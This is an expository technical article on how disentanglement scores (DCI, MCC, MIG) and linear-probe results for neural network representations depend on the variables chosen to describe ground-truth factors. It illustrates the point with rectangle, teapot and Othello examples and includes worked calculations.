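# How disentanglement scores and probing results depend on the choice of variables

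## Representations, factors and changes of coordinates

Disentanglement scores and probes both compare the numbers a neural network computes internally with properties of its inputs that a researcher has chosen, such as the width of an object in a picture or the colour of a piece on a game board. The researcher also chooses which variables express those properties. For example, they can use width or its logarithm, and they can describe an object by its width and height or by its area and shape. The result of the comparison can depend on this choice.

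### Representations, codes and factors

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers for a given input. That list is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer, and each number in it is a *code*, i.e. one coordinate of the representation. A *ground-truth factor* is a variable whose value the experimenter knows because it was used to make or label the data. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, rendered 200,000 images of a teapot and drew the values of five factors at random for each image: the two viewing angles (azimuth and elevation) and the amounts of red, green and blue. They then trained several models with ten codes each on these images and compared the codes with the factors.

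Disentanglement means that each code tracks one factor. This goal is older than the scores used to measure it. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) pointed out that an image results from light sources, object shapes and materials acting together, and that such factors tend to change independently of one another. They wanted representations that separate the factors. They distinguished this from learning *invariant features*, which are insensitive to some kinds of variation and so discard information. Since it is often hard to know in advance which information a later task will need, they concluded that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

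Eastwood and Williams proposed a checkable ideal for representations with as many codes as factors. The codes should be a scaled permutation of the factors, meaning that each code equals a different factor times a constant, in any order. Their experiments with teapot images show that this ideal is not always attainable. Azimuth runs around a circle, so any single number that tracks it has to jump somewhere. Several of the learned codes instead resembled the sine and cosine of the angle.

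### Probes and R²

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen *target* from a frozen representation ("frozen" means that the training adjusts the probe and leaves the network alone). The most common kind is the linear probe, which multiplies each code by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

prediction = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b

The constant b makes this map strictly affine rather than linear, but people usually call it linear. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives an example in which a network controls a robot arm, the instruction is to pick up a red mug, and the target is the height of the mug.

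The usual score for a numerical target is *R²*, the share of the target's variance that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean)

Suppose three rectangles have widths 1, 2 and 3, and a probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors sum to 0.5 and the squared deviations of the true widths from their mean sum to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the mean every time. For categorical targets, researchers report accuracy instead. *Linear decodability* is a linear probe's R² or accuracy, whichever applies.

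Probes are small because a large enough model can work out a target that the representation contains only in scrambled form, and the score then partly reflects the probe's own ability. Eastwood and Williams compared two probes on the same codes from a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them). A linear regressor predicted the five teapot factors with an average normalised error of 0.37, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit curved relationships, had an error of 0.09. Calling a factor "decodable" therefore means little without specifying the kind of probe.

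### One rectangle, several descriptions

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, use a dataset of rectangles to introduce the problem of choosing factors. They take length and width as the factors, and remark that the diagonal and the width would be another possible set. They then consider only whether a representation is disentangled with respect to length and width. In a later version, *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, they state explicitly that whether a representation of the rectangles is disentangled depends on the set of factors chosen.

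Area and aspect ratio are a third set of coordinates, useful because people often describe things by size and shape. A rectangle of width w and height h has area A = wh and aspect ratio r = w/h, from which we can recover w = √(Ar) and h = √(A/r). For example, a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high has area 4 and aspect ratio 4, while a 2-by-2 square has area 4 and aspect ratio 1. Either pair of numbers determines the rectangle completely, so both contain the same information.

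Whether a change to a rectangle affects one variable or two depends on how the rectangle is described. Doubling the width at constant height changes one variable in the width-height description, but both variables in the area-ratio description. Going from a 2-by-2 square to a 4-by-1 rectangle changes both width and height, but leaves the area the same and changes only the ratio. Disentanglement aims for each code to track one factor, so whether a representation counts as disentangled also depends on which variables are chosen as the factors.

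Each such description is a *parametrisation* of the set of rectangles. A *reparametrisation* is an invertible change of variables from one description to another, so it loses no information.

### Two places where coordinates can change

The change of variables can happen in the representation or in the factors that a researcher compares it with. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes a map from factors to codes that combines two steps. Some process turns the factors into an input, and the network turns that input into codes. Changing the representation's coordinates changes the map's output variables, while rewriting the factors changes its input variables and leaves the network unchanged.

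If a network has two codes equal to w and h, each code is a single factor when the factors are width and height. When the factors are area A and ratio r, the same codes are √(Ar) and √(A/r), so each depends on both factors, even though the network's activations have not changed.

Changes of coordinates also arise in the representation, because a network's internal coordinates are partly arbitrary. If a model computes its output scores by a linear map from the last hidden layer, one can mix that layer's coordinates and undo the mixing in the output map without changing the scores. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two such models that give identical scores on every input. They prove that, under some conditions that rule out redundant dimensions, the two last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the output layer has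 constant terms. The theorem concerns the last layer and does not by itself extend to earlier layers.

A linear probe can compensate for this kind of change. If the codes w and h are replaced by their sum s = w + h and difference d = w − h, a probe for width needs weights ½ and ½ instead of 1 and 0, since w = ½s + ½d. For the 4-by-1 rectangle, both probes give 4. The prediction for every input stays the same, and so does R², but a score built from the individual weights can change. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge a similar limitation. When the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, their measure of prediction error remains valid, but their measures of how closely codes and factors match one to one do not.

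If the codes remain w and h but the target changes from width to area, the linear R² drops below 1, because no weighted sum of w and h equals wh across a varied set of rectangles. Linearly mixing the codes therefore leaves a linear probe's score unchanged, but redescribing the target can change it. Calling the score "independent of coordinates" without specifying which coordinates, and which changes to them, conflates these two cases.

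### Four equivalence classes

Here, an *equivalence class* is a set of transformations that make no difference to a score or theorem. Joshi and colleagues list three standard classes. The broadest natural choice is the set of all invertible maps.

| Class | What it permits | Example with a rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | Reorder the variables and multiply each by a non-zero constant | (w, h) → (10h, 2w) |
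| Elementwise invertible maps | Reorder the variables and pass each one separately through an invertible function | (w, h) → (log w, h³) |
| Affine maps | Mix the variables by an invertible linear map and add constants | (w, h) → (w + h, w − h + 5) |
| All invertible maps | Anything smooth that one can undo | (w, h) → (wh, w/h) |

Permutation and rescaling is the narrowest class and is contained in the other three. Elementwise and affine maps overlap, but neither class contains the other. Taking the logarithm of the width is elementwise but not affine, while adding width to height is affine but not elementwise. Joshi and colleagues give the physical example of a resistor in a circuit, with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V as factors. The codes (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) rescale the factors, the codes (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) change them elementwise, and applying an invertible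 matrix to all four factors is an affine change.

A score is *invariant* under a class of transformations if applying any of them and refitting the probe leaves the score unchanged. *Coordinate-free* likewise means unchanged by every reparametrisation in a given class, applied on a given side, so the term is defined only when both the class and the side are stated.

Definitions of disentanglement disagree about which class of coordinate changes to allow. The ideal of Eastwood and Williams allows only permutation and rescaling. Sepliarskaia and colleagues allow each code to be any invertible function of one factor, which is the elementwise class. In their example, two factors are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, and the two codes are the fifteenth powers of the factors. The SAP score takes the R² of each factor's best single code and subtracts that of the second-best. This representation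 is perfectly disentangled by their definition, but its SAP score is only 0.32.

One can check that figure by hand. For a variable z uniform on [−1, 1], the average of zⁿ is 1/(n + 1) when n is even and zero when n is odd. With a single code, R² is the squared correlation between code and factor:

R² = (average of z¹⁶)² / (average of z² × average of z³⁰) = (1/17)² / (1/3 × 1/31) = 93/289 ≈ 0.32

The runner-up code is independent of the factor, so its R² is zero and the score equals the top code's R² of 0.32. Correlation is symmetric, so a code equal to z and a target equal to z¹⁵ would give the same score. A researcher can therefore produce the low score by transforming the target nonlinearly, just as the network can by transforming the code.

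A score that is invariant to more changes of coordinates can distinguish fewer representations. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, comes close to the widest possible invariance. Sepliarskaia and colleagues note that it reaches its maximum whenever an invertible relation links the two variables, even a curved one. When applied to a whole representation, it therefore cannot distinguish codes that equal width and height from codes that equal area and ratio, or from any other invertible mixture of width and height. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about linear R², which gives a perfect score both to a representation that mixes all the factors together and to one that lists them separately. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of the available scores, reports that every one of them assumes some shape for the relation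 between factors and codes, so using any of them means accepting such an assumption.

### Three questions

The rectangle example suggests that disentanglement scores must depend on how the factors are written down. How far a score falls, and whether rewriting the factors can reverse the ranking of two networks, depends on how the score is computed. A separate question is whether some descriptions are better than others. In the resistor circuit, Ohm's law and the dependence of resistance on temperature leave only two of the four quantities free to vary, so temperature and current alone would describe the circuit as well as all four do. Joshi and colleagues hold that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

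Linear decodability seems closer to coordinate-free, because a linear probe can easily absorb a linear change in the codes, but it still depends on how the target is defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case in which researchers probed a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate when the pieces were labelled "black" and "white", and 99% accurate when they were labelled "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a place in the model, a dataset and a definition of the feature.

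A successful probe does not by itself show that something inside the network matches a human concept, because a high score has other possible explanations. If a red mug was the only target object in the training data, a probe for "height of the object named in the instruction" may have picked up the height of the mug, as *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* points out. The network may also contain the information without using it; *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states that decodability does not imply reliance. And a representation rich enough in other respects may permit a linear readout of width and height without being organised around them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tests for this by also running the regression backwards, predicting the representation from the chosen factors to see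 how much of it they account for.

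## How the DCI scores are computed and what they ignore

The common disentanglement scores fall into two groups, according to *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020). Some require the experimenter to intervene on a factor, for instance by holding it fixed while the others vary. Others start from a table that relates every factor to every code and reduce it to a single number. The DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) start from such a table, whose entries come from ordinary probes.

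### From probes to scores

Suppose there are K factors and L codes. Eastwood and Williams train K probes, each of which predicts one factor from all L codes, and measure how much each probe relies on each code. These numbers form the *importance matrix* R, whose entry Rᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is the importance of code i for predicting factor j.

The disentanglement score comes from the rows:

1. Divide each row by its sum, Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ. The result is the share of code i's importance that goes to factor j.
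2. Take the entropy of each row to base K, H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ. Entropy measures spread. With this base it is 0 when a code matters for one factor only, and 1 when the code matters equally for all of them.
3. Set Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ).
4. Average over the codes, D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, where the weight ρᵢ is row i's share of all the importance in the matrix. A "dead" code that predicts nothing gets a weight near zero.

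Disentanglement is high when each code is important for only one factor. Completeness is computed the same way from the columns, and it is high when each factor's importance is concentrated in one code. Dividing a column by its sum shows how that factor's importance spreads over the codes. Cⱼ is 1 minus the entropy of this distribution, taken in base L, and C is the unweighted average of Cⱼ over the factors.

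Take two codes and two factors, width and height, and suppose that the probes give these importances:

| | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Code 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Row 1 sums to 1.2, so its shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy to base 2 is 0.811, which gives D₁ = 0.189. Row 2 sums to 0.8, with shares 0.125 and 0.875, entropy 0.544 and D₂ = 0.456. The matrix as a whole sums to 2, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4:

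D = 0.6 × 0.189 + 0.4 × 0.456 ≈ 0.30

The columns already sum to 1. The width column (0.9, 0.1) has entropy 0.469, so C₁ = 0.531, and the height column (0.3, 0.7) has entropy 0.881, so C₂ = 0.119. Their average is C ≈ 0.32. Entropy rises steeply as importance starts to spread beyond one code, so the completeness for width is only 0.53 even though one code has 90% of the width probe's importance.

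*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) scales the whole matrix R to sum to 1 and treats it as a joint probability distribution over pairs of a code and a factor. The weighted average D is then 1 minus the uncertainty that remains about the factor once the code is known, as a fraction of the maximum possible. The values of the codes and factors affect this calculation only through R.

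*Informativeness* is the only DCI score that measures how well the probes predict. Eastwood and Williams report the root-mean-square error after scaling each factor to a standard deviation of 1, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the mean. For a single factor, this error is √(1 − R²), so an error of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of 0.75. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) instead defines informativeness as 1 minus the loss, so that 1 is the best value for all three scores.

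D and C can be fairly high even when informativeness is very poor. *Measuring Disentanglement* includes a test in which eight codes are noise unrelated to the eight factors. When the probes are Lasso regressions (described below), both D and C exceed 0.3. The probes predict almost nothing, but they still learn a few small, spurious weights, and dividing these by the row or column sum makes them look like a pattern.

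### What the choice of probe does

Eastwood and Williams use two kinds of probe. One is the *Lasso*, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They first rescale every code and factor to mean 0 and variance 1, then take the absolute value of each weight as the importance. Without the rescaling, multiplying a code by ten would shrink its least-squares weight to a tenth and reduce its apparent importance. After rescaling, the Lasso scores stay the same when someone reorders, multiplies or shifts the codes or factors, but nonlinear changes can alter them.

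Curvature can worsen informativeness without changing D or C. Suppose width and height are independent and the codes are w³ and h³. A linear probe for width fits imperfectly, so informativeness gets worse. But h³ carries no information about width, so the probe uses only w³, and D and C stay at 1. If width and height are correlated, h³ can help the probe approximate the curve, and D can fall as well.

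The other probe is a random forest. A decision tree splits the data repeatedly by questions such as "is code 1 greater than 3?", and Eastwood and Williams define a code's importance as its share of all the splits in the forest. Replacing code 1 by its logarithm changes the question to "is the log of code 1 greater than log 3?", which separates the training examples in the same way. Tree-based scores therefore barely change when each code is transformed by its own invertible function. The same holds for gradient-boosted trees, which build many small trees one after another. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, DCI disentanglement stayed flat as they made each code an increasingly curved function of its factor.

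A nonlinear change to a factor, such as taking its logarithm, can change how a tree splits the data, because the splits are chosen to reduce the squared error in predicting that factor. Taking the logarithm of a code has no such effect. Suppose five rectangles have widths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A tree that predicts width first splits between 8 and 16, because the largest width accounts for most of the variance. A tree that predicts log width first splits near the middle. When several codes carry information about width, this difference can shift importance from one code to another.

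Mixing affects both probes. With the sum and difference codes from the previous section, a linear probe for width uses both codes, and a tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with many splits, some on each code.

The choice of probe can change which model looks best. Eastwood and Williams scored four representations of their teapot images. One came from principal components analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance in the pixels. The others came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a β-VAE (a version with a stronger constraint on the codes) and InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that its input codes can be recovered from the images.

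| Representation | D, Lasso | D, forest | Error, Lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Linear probes predict the factors best from InfoGAN's codes, but random forests predict them better from either autoencoder's codes. InfoGAN's codes hold somewhat less information about the factors than the autoencoders' codes do, but in a form that linear probes can use more easily.

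Eastwood and colleagues found a more drastic reversal on MPI3D-Real, a set of about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven labelled factors. With small neural networks as probes, a β-VAE has a disentanglement score of 0.46 and the raw pixels have 0.22. With random forests, the β-VAE has 0.39 and the raw pixels have 0.84, perhaps because a tree can single out individual pixels that respond to one factor, such as those in a patch of background. It would be odd to conclude from the random forest scores that raw pixels are twice as disentangled as the output of a model trained to disentangle.

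Different probes can also give different completeness scores for the same representation when its codes are redundant. *Measuring Disentanglement* tests a representation that holds two identical copies of each factor. Completeness is 1.0 with the Lasso, which puts all the weight on one copy, and 0.7 with a random forest, which uses both. The forest's score is consistent with the formula, which gives 1 − log₈2 ≈ 0.67 for an even split over two codes when there are four factors and eight codes.

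### What perfect scores prove

*Identifiability* theory studies when a learning method must recover the true factors, and up to which equivalence class. Eastwood and colleagues connect the DCI scores to this theory. They start from the result that R is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, if D = C = 1, the number of codes equals the number of factors, and each column of R sums to 1.

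D is a weighted average of scores that cannot exceed 1, so if D = 1, every row has zero entropy and therefore exactly one non-zero entry. Likewise, if C = 1, every column has exactly one non-zero entry. Since each column sums to 1, these entries must all be 1.

What this implies about the representation depends on the probe:

- Suppose linear probes predict every factor perfectly, and R contains their absolute weights, scaled so that each column sums to 1. Then each code equals one factor up to its sign. (The theorem assumes that codes and factors have variance 1, which removes any other scale.)
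- Suppose instead that the probe is a nonlinear map, invertible and differentiable, that again predicts perfectly. If Rᵢⱼ is zero exactly when the prediction of factor j does not depend on code i, then each code is an invertible function of one factor.

So D = C = 1 narrows the equivalence class to elementwise maps at best. Narrowing it further to permutation and sign also requires perfect prediction by a *linear* probe.

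The nonlinear theorem's condition on importance is easy to violate. A method that measures a code's average contribution to accuracy can return zero for a code that the probe uses, if the code helps on some inputs and hurts equally on others. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen with SAGE, which they use to obtain importances from neural-network probes. Random forests satisfy the condition, but the theorem does not cover them because they are not invertible. The theorems also concern only scores of exactly 1, so they give no bound on how far a representation with D = 0.95 may be from an elementwise copy of the factors.

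DCI-ES also adds two scores to the original three. *Explicitness* (E) measures how powerful a probe has to be before it can read the factors. To compute it, one trains probes of increasing capacity, such as deeper trees or wider networks, and plots their test loss against capacity. This plot is the *loss-capacity curve*. Then

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

where A is the area between the curve and the lowest loss that the representation reaches, κ is capacity, ℓ_base is the loss of a trivial guess and ℓ_best is the lowest loss possible. For example, let trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 have losses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, with ℓ_base = 1 and ℓ_best = 0. The area is 0.4 between depths 1 and 2 and 0.1 between depths 2 and 3, so A = 0.5. The denominator is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, and E = 0.5. If the depth-1 tree had already reached the lowest loss, E would be 1.

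*Size* is S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of codes. It penalizes large representations because they tend to do better on the other measures. On the robot-arm photographs, an autoencoder with 5 codes had an informativeness of 0.75 and an explicitness of 0.74, while one with 500 codes had 1.0 and 0.93. Part of the reason is that a linear probe on 500 codes has more weights to fit.

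People often call a representation "simple" if it is disentangled or if a simple probe can recover the factors from it, and explicitness (E) measures only the second property. Eastwood and colleagues mixed the true factors linearly so that every code contains every factor in roughly equal measure. In theory this representation has D = C = 0 and I = E = 1, so it is completely entangled even though a linear probe can easily recover the factors. This is a third link to identifiability, because if the weakest probes are linear, I = E = 1 means that the codes recover the factors up to an invertible linear map. Explicitness also depends on the choice of probe, and with random forests it falls to 0.72 for the same mixture.

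They then checked which score best predicts performance on 14 later tasks, using 30 trained representations and deliberately weak probes. With linear probes, explicitness correlated with performance at 0.96 and disentanglement at only 0.15. This is partly expected, because each task was either a weighted sum of the factors or a threshold on one of them, and explicitness measures how well weak probes recover the factors. With random forests, the gap was small (0.88 against 0.80). Disentanglement seems to matter mainly when the later model works on one coordinate at a time, as a tree does.

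### The rival scores and their equivalence classes

The most popular alternative is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). It computes the absolute correlation between every code and every factor, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages the correlations of those pairs. Of 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. The two main versions of MCC use Pearson correlation, which measures how close a relation is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to ranks and so is 1 for any relation that always rises.

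The *mutual information gap* (MIG) replaces correlation with mutual information. For each factor it takes the code that shares the most information with the factor, subtracts the figure for the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy:

MIG = [I(factor; best code) − I(factor; runner-up)] / H(factor)

MIG resembles completeness more than disentanglement, because it measures whether one code holds a factor, regardless of what else that code holds. Suppose width and height are whole numbers from 0 to 9, one code equals 10w + h, and the other code is constant. The first code determines both factors, so with fine enough bins both gaps are 1 and MIG is perfect. A probe for either factor would use only the first code, so that code's row in R would be (1, 1), giving C = 1 and D = 0.

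For each score, the table lists which classes of changes from the previous section leave it the same for every representation. Shifting a representation by a constant does not change any of the scores.

| Score | Changes to the codes | Changes to the factors |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, Pearson | Permutation and rescaling | Permutation and rescaling |
| MCC, Spearman | Elementwise invertible maps | Elementwise invertible maps |
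| Linear R², averaged over factors | Affine maps | Permutation and rescaling |
| MIG, before binning | Elementwise invertible maps | Elementwise invertible maps |
| DCI with Lasso probes | Permutation and rescaling | Permutation and rescaling |
| DCI with tree probes | Elementwise invertible maps | Permutation and rescaling |

The entry for MIG assumes that mutual information is known exactly. In practice, researchers estimate it by sorting values into bins, and a nonlinear change of variable moves values from one bin to another. Joshi and colleagues found that scores of this kind work poorly when each code is a nonlinear function of a single factor, and that MIG stays below 1 even when each code is a rescaled copy of one independent factor.

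Scores from different classes rank representations differently, so someone who tunes a model to maximise one score could end up with a different model by using another. *Measuring Disentanglement* compares how each score ranks the representations from 36 versions of a β-VAE, each with a different combination of constraint strength and number of codes, trained on two image datasets. The rankings often agreed only weakly and were sometimes negatively correlated, even for scores designed to measure the same property.

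The scores can disagree widely on the angles in the teapot images. When the codes are the cosine and sine of each angle, the same review reports a random-forest disentanglement of 1.0, a completeness of 0.7 and a MIG of 0.0. MIG is low here because it measures the gap in mutual information between the two codes most informative about a factor, and cosine and sine are about equally informative about the angle.

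### Tests with encoders of known structure

When a trained network gets a low score, it is hard to tell whether the network or the score is at fault. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by not training an encoder. They draw factors from a chosen distribution, usually five factors and 1,000 samples, and apply a formula to them to produce the codes. Since they know exactly how the codes relate to the factors, they can attribute any wrong verdict to the score. This design shows which conditions produce such errors, but it gives little evidence of how often they occur with real networks.

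**Correlated factors.** Suppose width and height have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the codes are w + ½h and h + ½w. Each code mixes both factors, whatever ρ is. From the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, the Pearson correlation between each code and its best-matching factor is

(1 + ½ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

which equals MCC here, because both pairs give the same value. At ρ = 0 it is 0.89, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 0.99. The encoder has not changed. Width and height have simply become so similar that a mixture of the two resembles either one.

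The other scores do not change with the correlation in this example. Width equals 4/3 of the first code minus 2/3 of the second at any correlation, so linear R² is always 1. The importances are in the ratio 2 to 1, so a linear probe without a penalty gives D = 1 − 0.918 ≈ 0.08 at both values of ρ. In the full experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for an entangled encoder, while DCI disentanglement fell to near zero for almost any degree of mixing. Joshi and colleagues also count the low DCI scores as an error, a false negative, because the codes still contain all the information and the scores would make this encoder hard to tell from a useless one. That judgement assumes the affine class, whereas a score near zero is correct under Eastwood and Williams's ideal of one code per factor.

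If an encoder copies some of the factors exactly and drops the rest, MCC is 1.0, even when only one factor out of ten is kept, because MCC averages only over the pairs it can form. Linear R² falls as factors are dropped. When the factors are independent, it is roughly the fraction kept, or 0.1 in this example.

Joshi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how DCI disentanglement behaves when an encoder omits factors. They state that it remains perfect when nine of ten factors are missing, and they prove that it tends to 1 as the sample grows. But in their plotted experiment, it declines steadily as the encoder omits more factors.

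A difference in how the importances are scaled could explain the conflict. The proof assumes that a lost factor has importances near zero, so its column adds almost nothing to the weighted average. That fits the raw Lasso weights of the 2018 paper. But forest importances are shares of a total, so each column sums to 1 even when the forest has fit only noise. With one code and ten factors, each column has a single entry, equal to 1, so the code appears equally important for all ten factors and D is 0 instead of 1. With five codes and ten factors, if the noise spreads evenly, each code has importance 1 for its own factor and 0.2 for each of the five lost ones. Each code then has one share of 0.5 and five of 0.1, so the base-10 entropy is 0.65 and D is 0.35.

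Half of each code's importance goes to its own factor and a tenth goes to each lost factor, which fits the gradual decline in the plot.

Under either scaling, informativeness shows when the codes omit a factor, because no probe can predict that factor from them. *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) adds a safeguard to the disentanglement score by multiplying it by rank(R)/K. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows in R, so one code for ten factors has rank 1, and a score of 1 becomes 0.1.

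Representations often have many more codes than factors. In one test, Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over a separate group of codes, such as a sine and a cosine. No code mixes factors, and each group fully determines its factor. DCI disentanglement stays near 1.0. MCC can match only one code to each factor, and its Pearson version's score falls from about 0.85 when there are twice as many codes as factors to about 0.65 when there are ten times as many.

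When every code is a linear mixture of all the factors, adding more codes misleadingly raises DCI's disentanglement score, from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many codes as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. This is probably because, among fifty random mixtures of five factors, a few happen to lie close to each factor, and the probes rely mostly on those. Anyone comparing a small representation with a large one could mistake this effect for better disentanglement.

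Having many codes relative to the number of samples also inflates MCC. Even if the codes are random numbers, the best match among m codes over n samples has an expected correlation of roughly √(2 ln m / n), which is about 0.18 for a language-model layer with 4,096 codes and 500 samples. The formula underestimates the effect in small samples. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many codes as samples and as many factors as codes. Under such conditions, DCI disentanglement rises moderately, while R², computed on held-out data, stays near zero. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting every score next to its value for a random encoder with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples.

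## What happens when the ground-truth factors are redescribed

The tests in the previous section change the codes and keep the factors fixed. If we instead rewrite the factors, the DCI scores can fall from perfect to zero even though the network computes the same numbers as before.

### Rotating the rectangle's factors

Take an encoder whose two codes are log w and log h, the logarithms of a rectangle's width and height, and suppose that these vary independently and with equal variance. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the logs of area and aspect ratio are

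log A = log w + log h

log r = log w − log h

Linear probes can therefore predict the factors perfectly in either description. This separates the effect of choosing different axes from the effect of curvature. The numbers below are calculated from the DCI formulas and are not published measurements.

When the factors are log w and log h, each probe uses one code, the importance matrix has a single nonzero entry in each row and column, and D = C = 1. When the factors are log A and log r, each probe uses both codes. If all variables are rescaled to variance 1, all four weights are 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in absolute value. Every row and column is split evenly, so the entropies are all 1 and D = C = 0. Informativeness is still perfect, with R² = 1 for both factors.

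A second encoder has codes log A and log r. It holds the same information as the first, and each encoder's codes are sums and differences of the other's, up to a constant factor.

| | Factors log w, log h | Factors log A, log r |
|---|---|---|
| Codes log w, log h | D = C = 1 | D = C = 0 |
| Codes log A, log r | D = C = 0 | D = C = 1 |

Redescribing the factors reverses the ranking of the two encoders. The first encoder scores higher if the programmer chose width and height as the settings of the program that draws the rectangles, and the second scores higher if the programmer chose size and shape. The images could be identical in both cases.

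The reversal does not depend much on equal variances. If log w has twice the standard deviation of log h, the first encoder still has D = 0 against area and ratio, with C = 0.08, and the second encoder has D = 0.08 and C = 0 against width and height. The reversal does not depend on linear probes either. If log w and log h have the same distribution, swapping them leaves log A unchanged and flips the sign of log r, so a random forest gives the two codes about equal importance and D is again close to 0.

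### Smaller rotations

If we plot each rectangle as a point with log w on one axis and log h on the other, the axes for area and ratio are the two diagonals. Apart from a change of sign, the change of factors is a rotation by 45 degrees. For a rotation by an angle θ, the new factors are

f₁ = cos θ · log w + sin θ · log h

f₂ = −sin θ · log w + cos θ · log h

Each code then has importance cos θ for one factor and sin θ for the other, so its larger share is cos θ / (cos θ + sin θ). At 10 degrees this share is 0.985 / (0.985 + 0.174) = 0.85. The entropy of the split (0.85, 0.15) is 0.61, so D = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. Completeness equals D at every angle because the importance matrix is symmetric.

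| Rotation | D, absolute weights | D, squared weights | MCC | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5° | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1 |

With absolute weights, D falls mostly in the first few degrees. The encoders' ranking reverses at 22.5 degrees, where both have a D of 0.13. So over much of the range, neither encoder looks disentangled, and a small difference in the factors determines which one scores higher.

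The squared weights in the table are an equally reasonable measure of importance. When the codes are independent and have variance 1, a squared weight is the share of the factor's variance that the code accounts for. At 10 degrees the shares are 0.97 and 0.03 instead of 0.85 and 0.15, and D is twice as high. The Lasso's penalty also affects D. With independent codes, it reduces each absolute weight by a constant, to a minimum of zero. If the constant is 0.1, a rotation of less than 5.7 degrees has no effect on D, and at 10 degrees D is 0.61. A published value of D for a slightly rotated representation therefore depends a good deal on settings that papers may not emphasise.

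Sepliarskaia and colleagues object to the same steepness. Their example has eleven factors and eleven codes, and each code has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. They consider this representation disentangled, but its DCI score is 0.6, because even a small remainder adds a lot of entropy when it is spread evenly. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* also notes that the logarithm in the entropy pushes scores towards zero. MCC has the opposite weakness, since it is still 0.71 at 45 degrees, when each code is an equal mixture of both factors.

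*Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) gives an example of this kind of rotation with images. It starts from an image generator with one code for the colour of a room's wall and another for the colour of its floor, then rotates the two axes. The codes follow a standard normal distribution, which rotation does not change, so they stay statistically independent. But changing one code now changes both colours. In this case, a learning method could not use independence alone to choose between the original and rotated axes.

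### Logarithms and other changes of scale

Rewriting each factor separately is a milder change than a rotation, because each new factor still depends on only one old factor. How much the rewriting matters depends mainly on the probe.

A flexible probe scores about the same whether it predicts a width or its logarithm. Suppose its predictions are typically off by 10% of the true width, and log w is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its R² is then about 0.99 for log w and 0.98 for w. The gap comes from the largest rectangles, whose errors count for more on the original scale. Importance can still move between codes that carry the same information, as in the earlier example of a tree that splits the data at different widths.

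A linear probe has to approximate a curve by a straight line. If the code is w, the factor is log w, and log w is normally distributed with standard deviation s, then

R² = s² / (e^(s²) − 1)

This value is 0.88 for s = 0.5 and 0.58 for s = 1. About two thirds of the widths lie in a range whose upper end is 2.7 times its lower end when s = 0.5, and 7.4 times when s = 1. The same change of scale therefore lowers the value more on a dataset with a wider range of sizes.

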